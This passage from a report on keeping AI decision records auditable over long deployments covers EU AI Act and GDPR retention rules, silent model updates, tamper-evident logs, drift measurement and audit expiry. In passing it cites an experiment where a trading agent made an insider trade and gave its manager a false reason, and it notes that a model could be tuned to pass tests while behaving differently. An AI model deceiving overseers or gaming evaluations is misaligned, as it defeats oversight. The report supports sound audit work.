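The Illinois law defines deployment as making a model available to others, so internal use does not count. If a developer withdrew a model from customers in 2034 but kept using it internally until 2040, it could discard the report in 2039. The retention rule also covers only the report. The section that requires the audit sets no period for keeping the test results and interviews on which the report is based. The auditor may not have these records either, because the developer may forbid it to copy or keep documents. If neither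 the developer nor the auditor kept them, a later auditor could not check the report's conclusion.

### A system in use from 2028 to 2040

The timeline below covers twelve years of use of the housing benefit system. It assumes that the provider and the council keep only the minimum and that the system is new in 2028. If the provider had already sold the same design before December 2027, it would at first have none of these duties.

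| Date | Event | Effect on the records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | The system goes on the market and the council starts using it | The ten years for the technical file begin |
| 10 June 2030 | The council follows the system's recommendation and refuses an applicant | The six months for this log begin |
| 10 December 2030 | The six months end | The council deletes the log |
| 20 May 2031 | The applicant suspects that the system had the wrong income for her, and complains | Nobody can check what the system received |
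| 1 March 2038 | The ten years end | The provider discards the technical file |
| 15 January 2039 | An auditor asks how the provider tested the system on disabled applicants | Nobody can produce the test reports |
| 1 March 2040 | The council stops using the system | A five-year period like the one in Illinois would begin |
| 1 March 2045 | | That period would end |

Nobody is required to keep the system's file during its last two years of use. A provider that still sells or updates the system would probably keep the file, since Article 11 requires up-to-date documentation. The file is more likely to be lost if the provider has moved on to other products or gone out of business. The Act leaves each member state to decide how to keep the file available after a bankruptcy, and requires this only until the ten years are over.

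The logs disappear much sooner. If the council decides 20,000 applications a year, the system handles 240,000 in twelve years, but the logs never cover more than about 10,000 of them, or 4%. An auditor who suspected in 2039 that the system had become harsher since 2030 would have no logs from 2030 to compare.

Logs must be kept for at least six months, and the period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose. If applicants have a year to appeal, a council that deletes the logs after six months is probably breaking this rule. But the Act doesn't define "appropriate", so the council might not find out that its period was too short until someone needs a log it has deleted.

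Regulators could also find that the logs they need have been deleted. In 2026 the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to order companies to keep any data and documents it needs to check their compliance. This power mainly covers AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models. An order cannot recover logs that a company has already deleted. The Office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, so a company that keeps its logs for only six months could delete the evidence four and a half years before that deadline.

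Counting five years from the end of use would solve both problems. The file would last until 2045, as would the logs if the rule covered them, so the applicant in 2031 and the auditor in 2039 would both get an answer. The main difficulty is that a provider may not know when use ends. A frontier developer that runs its model on its own computers knows when it switches the model off, but a company that has sold software to 40 councils would need each council to report when it stopped using the software. This is probably one reason product laws count from a sale, which the seller can date. A provider could still count from the end of use by requiring its customers to give notice, or by keeping the file until it had heard from all of them.

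### Why data protection law favours deletion

The difficulty with keeping every log is that the logs describe people's incomes, disabilities and families. If the council kept them all until 2045, it would hold some of this information for 17 years, and a single leak could expose all of it. Storage space is not a serious obstacle for a system like this. At 5 kilobytes per application, all 240,000 logs would take up 1.2 gigabytes, which fits easily on a phone.

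The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR takes precedence over the AI Act here, because Articles 19 and 26 of the Act set the six-month minimum for logs "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. A council that wants to keep logs for longer needs a reason, and the possibility that an auditor might want them one day is unlikely to be good enough.

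Appeals and planned audits are better reasons for keeping logs. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse a request for deletion if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to deal with a legal claim. Before the council switches the system on, it should therefore write down which appeals and audits the logs are for and how long each could take. Otherwise it may delete embarrassing logs and cite privacy as the reason.

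The council cannot use these reasons to keep the sensitive data from a bias test, such as ethnic origin, once it has corrected the bias. It can still keep the test program, the group definitions and the totals for each group, provided the totals do not identify anyone. A later auditor could use these to check the arithmetic and the method, but not whether the original data were right.

The council could avoid much of the conflict by setting different retention periods for different types of record. Technical files, test reports and version histories contain little personal data, so the provider could keep them until five years after the system's last use. With a one-year limit on appeals, the council might keep the log of each decision for 18 months after it is made, or longer if a complaint is open. It would then have kept the log of the June 2030 refusal until December 2031, well after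 the applicant complained.

The council could study changes over many years by keeping a random sample of 1,000 applications a year, with codes in place of names. After twelve years it would have 12,000 records instead of 240,000. If an auditor rechecked one year's sample and found mistakes in 10% of the decisions, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 15% between two years would be clear. The sample would seldom help an individual, because 95% of applicants would not be in it. Coded records are still personal data if the council can link them back to people, so it would have to justify keeping them.

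The council could also print the main inputs and the version number on each refusal letter. The applicant would then have her own copy of the most important part of the log, however soon the council deleted its copy. She could also have noticed the wrong income in June 2030 instead of eleven months later.

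## How do records stay usable while the system changes?

Years later, even an intact log is of little use to an auditor who cannot tell which version of the system produced it. The organisation has to record changes as they happen, test any model it may lose access to while that model is still available, and repeat audits when changes make the last one out of date.

Suppose that from October 2027 to October 2034, a city uses a system to screen applications for a heating allowance. A language model hosted on its supplier's computers reads applicants' letters and extracts facts such as their income. A small scoring model then recommends granting or refusing the allowance, and a caseworker decides. The system handles 20,000 applications a year.

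### What changes during a long deployment

The city controls only some of the changes. The provider may retrain the scoring model or rewrite the prompt, which is the standing instruction to the language model. A connected tool may change, for example if the tax office's database starts to report income before tax instead of after it. When energy prices rise, more people with jobs may apply. Caseworkers who know the system's weak points leave. The rules also change. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, report that US banking regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026 and excluded generative AI and AI agents from the new version. Someone auditing a bank's decisions from 2025 would need the old guidance.

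Updates by the supplier of a hosted model are the hardest to see. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine developers disclose about the models they serve to customers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented how to request a fixed version, and only four documented changes in behaviour by version. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model being served was the one described in the developer's safety reports. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases. DeepSeek published those changes, so an auditor could match a dated log entry to a release.

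Customers can detect some updates themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap method, which asks a model for a single word and watches for shifts in the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. Hourly checks of 189 hosted models over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected models that anyone can download, which users might expect to stay the same. Two hosting companies replied that they could not share details, so the causes remain unknown.

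*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes that customers block an update until it passes tests for each kind of risk. The city can do this only with updates it can postpone. For the rest, it can run the same few dozen letters through the system every night and check whether the answers change.

### Reconstructing one decision

Ren and colleagues suggest testing an organisation's records by checking whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from them alone. None of the studies of AI trading agents they reviewed recorded all five elements needed for this, and the best recorded three. These were research projects, so banks' own records may be better.

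For the city, a complete record of one refusal might look like this.

| What to store | Entry for a refusal on 7 November 2028 | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Language model version of May 2027, scoring model 2.3 | Nobody knows which models to examine |
| Configuration | Prompt 14, income limit of €1,300 a month | An auditor could test the right model with the wrong instructions |
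| Input | The applicant's letter, as the model received it | Nobody can tell whether the letter or the model was wrong |
| Data sources | Tax database, which had no income for her that year | A later correction to the database could make the decision look careless |
| Output | Monthly income of €1,510, recommendation to refuse | Nobody can tell which part of the system made a mistake |
| Human action | A caseworker accepted the recommendation after 12 seconds | Nobody can tell whether a person checked it |

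The city could also store the language model's explanation of its answer, but only as a claim to test. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a trading agent made an insider trade and gave its manager a false reason. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) classes a database's reply as an observation and a model's statement about what the reply means as an interpretation.

The records must also refer to one another. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) reports a test in which a language model acted as auditor for 44 runs of an automated trading system. The model found all the evidence it needed and could replay all 44 decisions when the files were linked and organised by stage, but it found 43.2% of the evidence and could replay none of the decisions when the same files were unorganised. The researchers were testing their own record system, and a patient human might have done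 better with the unorganised files. Still, the city can avoid much of the problem by putting the same case number on every record.

Ordinary logs also tend to leave out the options a system passed over. *Brain API* (2026) lists six questions that an auditor might ask about an automated decision. An auditor could answer two of them from a log of what the system allowed or rejected, and all six from a fuller record that included the passed-over options. For the heating allowance, this means storing the score and the cut-off as well as the word "refuse".

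### When the supplier withdraws the model

The provider can keep a copy of the scoring model and rerun it years later. It usually cannot do this with the hosted language model, because the supplier does not share the model file. Another host may still offer the model after the supplier retires it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days. But the other host may use different filters or settings, so its copy may give different answers.

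Rerunning a language model may not reproduce its original decision, even while the model is still available. According to Ren and colleagues, leading models in one experiment repeated their decisions on identical inputs 50% to 96% of the time. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes a model that handled the same faulty trade record three times. It set the record aside every time but referred it to a person only once. An auditor who compared only the decisions to set the record aside would have missed this difference.

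The model's original response is the best substitute for a rerun. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that stores each request to a model with its settings and the reply. To replay a case, the software returns the stored reply without contacting the supplier and reruns only the steps that follow. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a result can be traced without an identical rerun if the organisation has kept the inputs, the checks it applied and the result it accepted.

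A stored response shows what the model did with one letter, but not what it would have done if the applicant had been a man or had written in another language. The city needs to test this while it can still run the model. It could run 500 past letters through the model, along with pairs of letters that differ in a single detail, and save all the answers. The saved answers would cover only the questions that someone had thought to test by then.

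Using a downloadable model avoids the problem, because the city can keep the file. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Some hosts offer a similar guarantee. Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a short string that changes if the file changes, and lets customers keep using old versions.

### Showing that nobody altered a record

An organisation that faces a lawsuit has a motive to edit its logs. The city can make later edits detectable in three steps:

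1. **Hash each record.** If someone changes €1,510 to €1,150, the hash no longer matches. But a dishonest employee could simply calculate a new one.
2. **Chain the entries.** Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Changing entry 5,000 therefore breaks the link to entry 5,001, and the employee would have to recalculate every later entry.
3. **Send the latest hash outside.** Every night, the city sends the newest hash to an independent timestamping service, which records when it arrived. The employee can rebuild the chain on the city's computers but cannot change the copy held elsewhere.

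An auditor later recalculates the chain and compares it with the outside copies. A match shows that nobody has changed the entries since the city sent those hashes, but not that the entries were true. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish tampering after the hashes are sent from fabrication beforehand. If an employee invents a record at 3 p.m. and the city sends the hash at midnight, the false record will pass every later check.

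A matching hash also doesn't show that the records are complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a project that monitored public web addresses with a tool that stopped reading after about 8 megabytes. The hash of a cut-off page was correct, but it covered only the part the tool had read. They propose that each important record state whether the reading finished, which cases it came from and what it left out. The city can also compare its log with an independent count. If the post room registered 20,000 applications and the log contains 19,940, someone should look for the other 60.

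Chained logs can conflict with the duty to delete personal data, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The city can solve this by chaining only hashes of the records and storing the records separately. Someone could still work out a short deleted record by trying likely contents until the hash matched. To prevent this, the city can add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, and delete the number with the record.

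### Measuring drift

Drift is a change in a system's performance that happens because the data or the world has changed since testing. It can happen even if nobody modifies the model. Incident reports are a poor way to find drift because no single event stands out. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI, notes that this is why the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline.

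The most direct check is to have staff decide a sample of cases again, which takes time. A cheaper early warning is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders have long used to monitor credit scores. It compares the share of cases in each score band at the time of testing (e) with the share now (a), and adds up the results for all the bands:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

| Score band | Share in 2027 tests | Share in late 2030 | Contribution |
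|---|---|---|---|
| Low need | 20% | 40% | 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.139 |
| Medium need | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High need | 50% | 30% | −0.2 × ln 0.6 = 0.102 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The city's figure of 0.241 is just below the threshold for a large change and deserves a closer look.

The PSI measures changes in scores, not in mistakes. It could rise because many people with less need have applied, even if the system judges them all correctly. It could also stay at zero after the council changes the rules for the allowance, because the model would give the same scores even though some of the right answers had changed. The city therefore has staff recheck 400 recent decisions. They find 48 mistakes, or 12%, compared with 5% in a test of the same size in 2027. The margins of error are about three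 and two percentage points, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

### When an audit expires

A system can change the day after an audit or stay the same for years, so an expiry date is easy to enforce but may not match when the findings stop being valid. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions fail. An auditor of the city's system could write that the conclusion expires after two years, or sooner if the city replaces either model, the PSI passes 0.25 or more than 8% of decisions in a quarterly sample are wrong.

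The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same organisation keeps using the system (Article 43, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). A recital on the website of DATUREX, a German data protection firm, gives as examples a new operating system, a new software architecture and a new purpose. Replacing the language model would probably count, but a small change to the prompt is harder to classify.

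Abraham and Bucknall would replace such general terms with three triggers. A large change in a model's capabilities would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable shift in its behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or prompt would require a disclosure. This is more practical than treating every change as either trivial or a reason to start again. The numerical limits still need to be set, and a developer could tune a model to pass the tests while the model's behaviour changed in ways the tests don't cover.

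More frequent checks reduce the number of people a fault affects before anyone notices. If a fault starts at a random moment and the next check always catches it, it goes unnoticed for half the interval between checks on average.

| Check | Average delay | Decisions affected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | 6 months | 10,000 | Slow |
| Quarterly retest, as under AIUC-1 | 6–7 weeks | 2,500 | Covers only the chosen tests |
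| Daily automatic monitoring | 12 hours | About 27 | Covers only what a program can measure |

Daily monitoring looks far better here, but a program cannot judge whether caseworkers have stopped reading the letters. Monitoring also raises false alarms. If the city monitors 20 unrelated measures, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, it will get at least one on about 66 days a year. Staff may start to ignore the alarms. The city also usually runs the monitoring itself, so an outside auditor still has to check that it works.

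Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic audits for slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and automatic monitoring for things that change quickly.

### Changes approved in advance

Requiring a new review for every update would discourage providers from fixing faults. US medical device law offers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits this plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, it can make the planned changes without asking again.

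FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan in which the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The 2025 edition keeps these three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan will generally be selling the device illegally.

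The FDA's hypothetical examples show which changes need a new authorisation. One manufacturer plans to retrain a patient monitor so that it raises fewer false alarms. It may release the new version if the monitor still detects almost as many emergencies as the original. If the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation to advertise this. Another manufacturer retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to test it against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. It also needs a new authorisation, because the approval covers the test method as well as the change.

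Comparing each update with the original device prevents a slow decline. Suppose the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could lower the detection rate from 90% to 80%. If it always compared with the original, the rate should stay at 88% or above. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for overall accuracy, but the manufacturer compared its results for subgroups with the previous version's. Accuracy for a subgroup could therefore still slip a little with each update.

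Few manufacturers used such plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had one.

The EU has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned them and assessed them during the conformity assessment. But the provider of a benefits system does this assessment itself, so it can approve its own plan, whereas an American device manufacturer needs the FDA's approval.

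### Systems already in use when EU duties begin

Systems already on the market when the AI Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027 are exempt, and so are later copies of them. The European Union clarified in its 2026 amendments that the exemption depends on when the first copy went on the market. A provider that sold one copy of a loan model in November 2027 could still sell identical copies to other banks in 2032 without meeting the high-risk duties.

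Only a significant change to the design ends the exemption, so providers have a reason to postpone improvements or describe them as minor. An auditor needs dated proof of the first sale and a complete list of design changes since then. The city's system must comply by August 2030 in any case, because it is intended for a public authority.

### One benefits system from 2027 to 2034

The city's records now have to support a court case about the refusal of 7 November 2028.

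| Date | Event | What the city stores |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The system goes into use | Versions, test results, proof of first sale |
| November 2028 | The city refuses the applicant, who appeals in January | The full decision record, kept while her case is open |
| March 2029 | The supplier withdraws its language model, and the provider switches to another supplier's | Answers from both models to 500 randomly chosen letters, date and reason for the change |
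| January 2031 | The provider retrains the scoring model because of drift | The old scoring model, the PSI, test results before and after |
| May 2033 | A court hears the applicant's case | The judgment and any corrections |
| October 2034 | The city stops using the system | A final copy of the records it still needs |

In court, the applicant argues that the system misread her letter, which gave her monthly income as €1,150. The court needs a different record to answer each of its questions.

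| Question | Record | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which model read the letter? | Version list | The one withdrawn in March 2029 |
| What income did it extract? | Stored response | €1,510, above the limit of €1,300 |
| Did this change the recommendation? | Copy of scoring model 2.3 | Yes, a rerun with €1,150 recommends granting the allowance |
| Did a person check the letter? | Record of human action | Probably not, in 12 seconds |
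| Has the city edited the log since? | Chained hashes and outside timestamps | No, they match those from that night |
| Did the AI Act's high-risk duties apply? | Proof of first sale and list of changes | No, the system was still exempt |

Without the stored response, the city might have sent the letter to the new supplier's model. If that model had read €1,150 correctly, the city might have concluded that there had been no mistake. The switch in March 2029 was probably a significant design change, which would have ended the exemption 17 months before the 2030 deadline.

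The court may also ask how many other people the old model harmed. In the March 2029 test, the model misread the income in 10 of the 500 letters, or 2%. With a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, this suggests between 160 and 640 misread applications a year, though not all of these would have led to a different decision. The city can't find most of the people affected, because it deleted the logs of closed cases after 18 months to protect applicants' privacy. It could write to everyone it refused before March 2029 and offer a review, if its ordinary case files still list them.

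### Handover, supplier failure and cost

By 2033, the people who chose the system may all have left. Their successors need to know why the city accepted certain risks and what each field in the log means. The city can test its handover once a year by asking someone who has never worked on the system to reconstruct three old decisions from the records alone. Any question they have to ask a colleague points to a gap in the records.

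The city can lose a supplier faster than an employee. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. To prepare for a provider's bankruptcy, the city can pay a third party, called an escrow agent, to hold a copy of the scoring model, its code and its documentation and release them if the provider fails. The city should check that the copy runs. Escrow will seldom cover the hosted language model, because the provider doesn't own it.

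Storage is cheap even with scanned letters. At 10 megabytes per application, seven years of them would fit on one ordinary disk. It costs far more to protect that much personal information and to find anything in it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that recording every fragment of a model's output produces thousands of events with no clear decision among them. The city can keep one complete record of each decision and link it to the letter in the existing case file instead of copying the letter.

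Old models need some maintenance too. The scoring model may be only a few megabytes, but software from 2027 may not run on a computer from 2033. The provider should save the whole software environment with the model and rerun a few old cases every year to check that it still gives the same scores.
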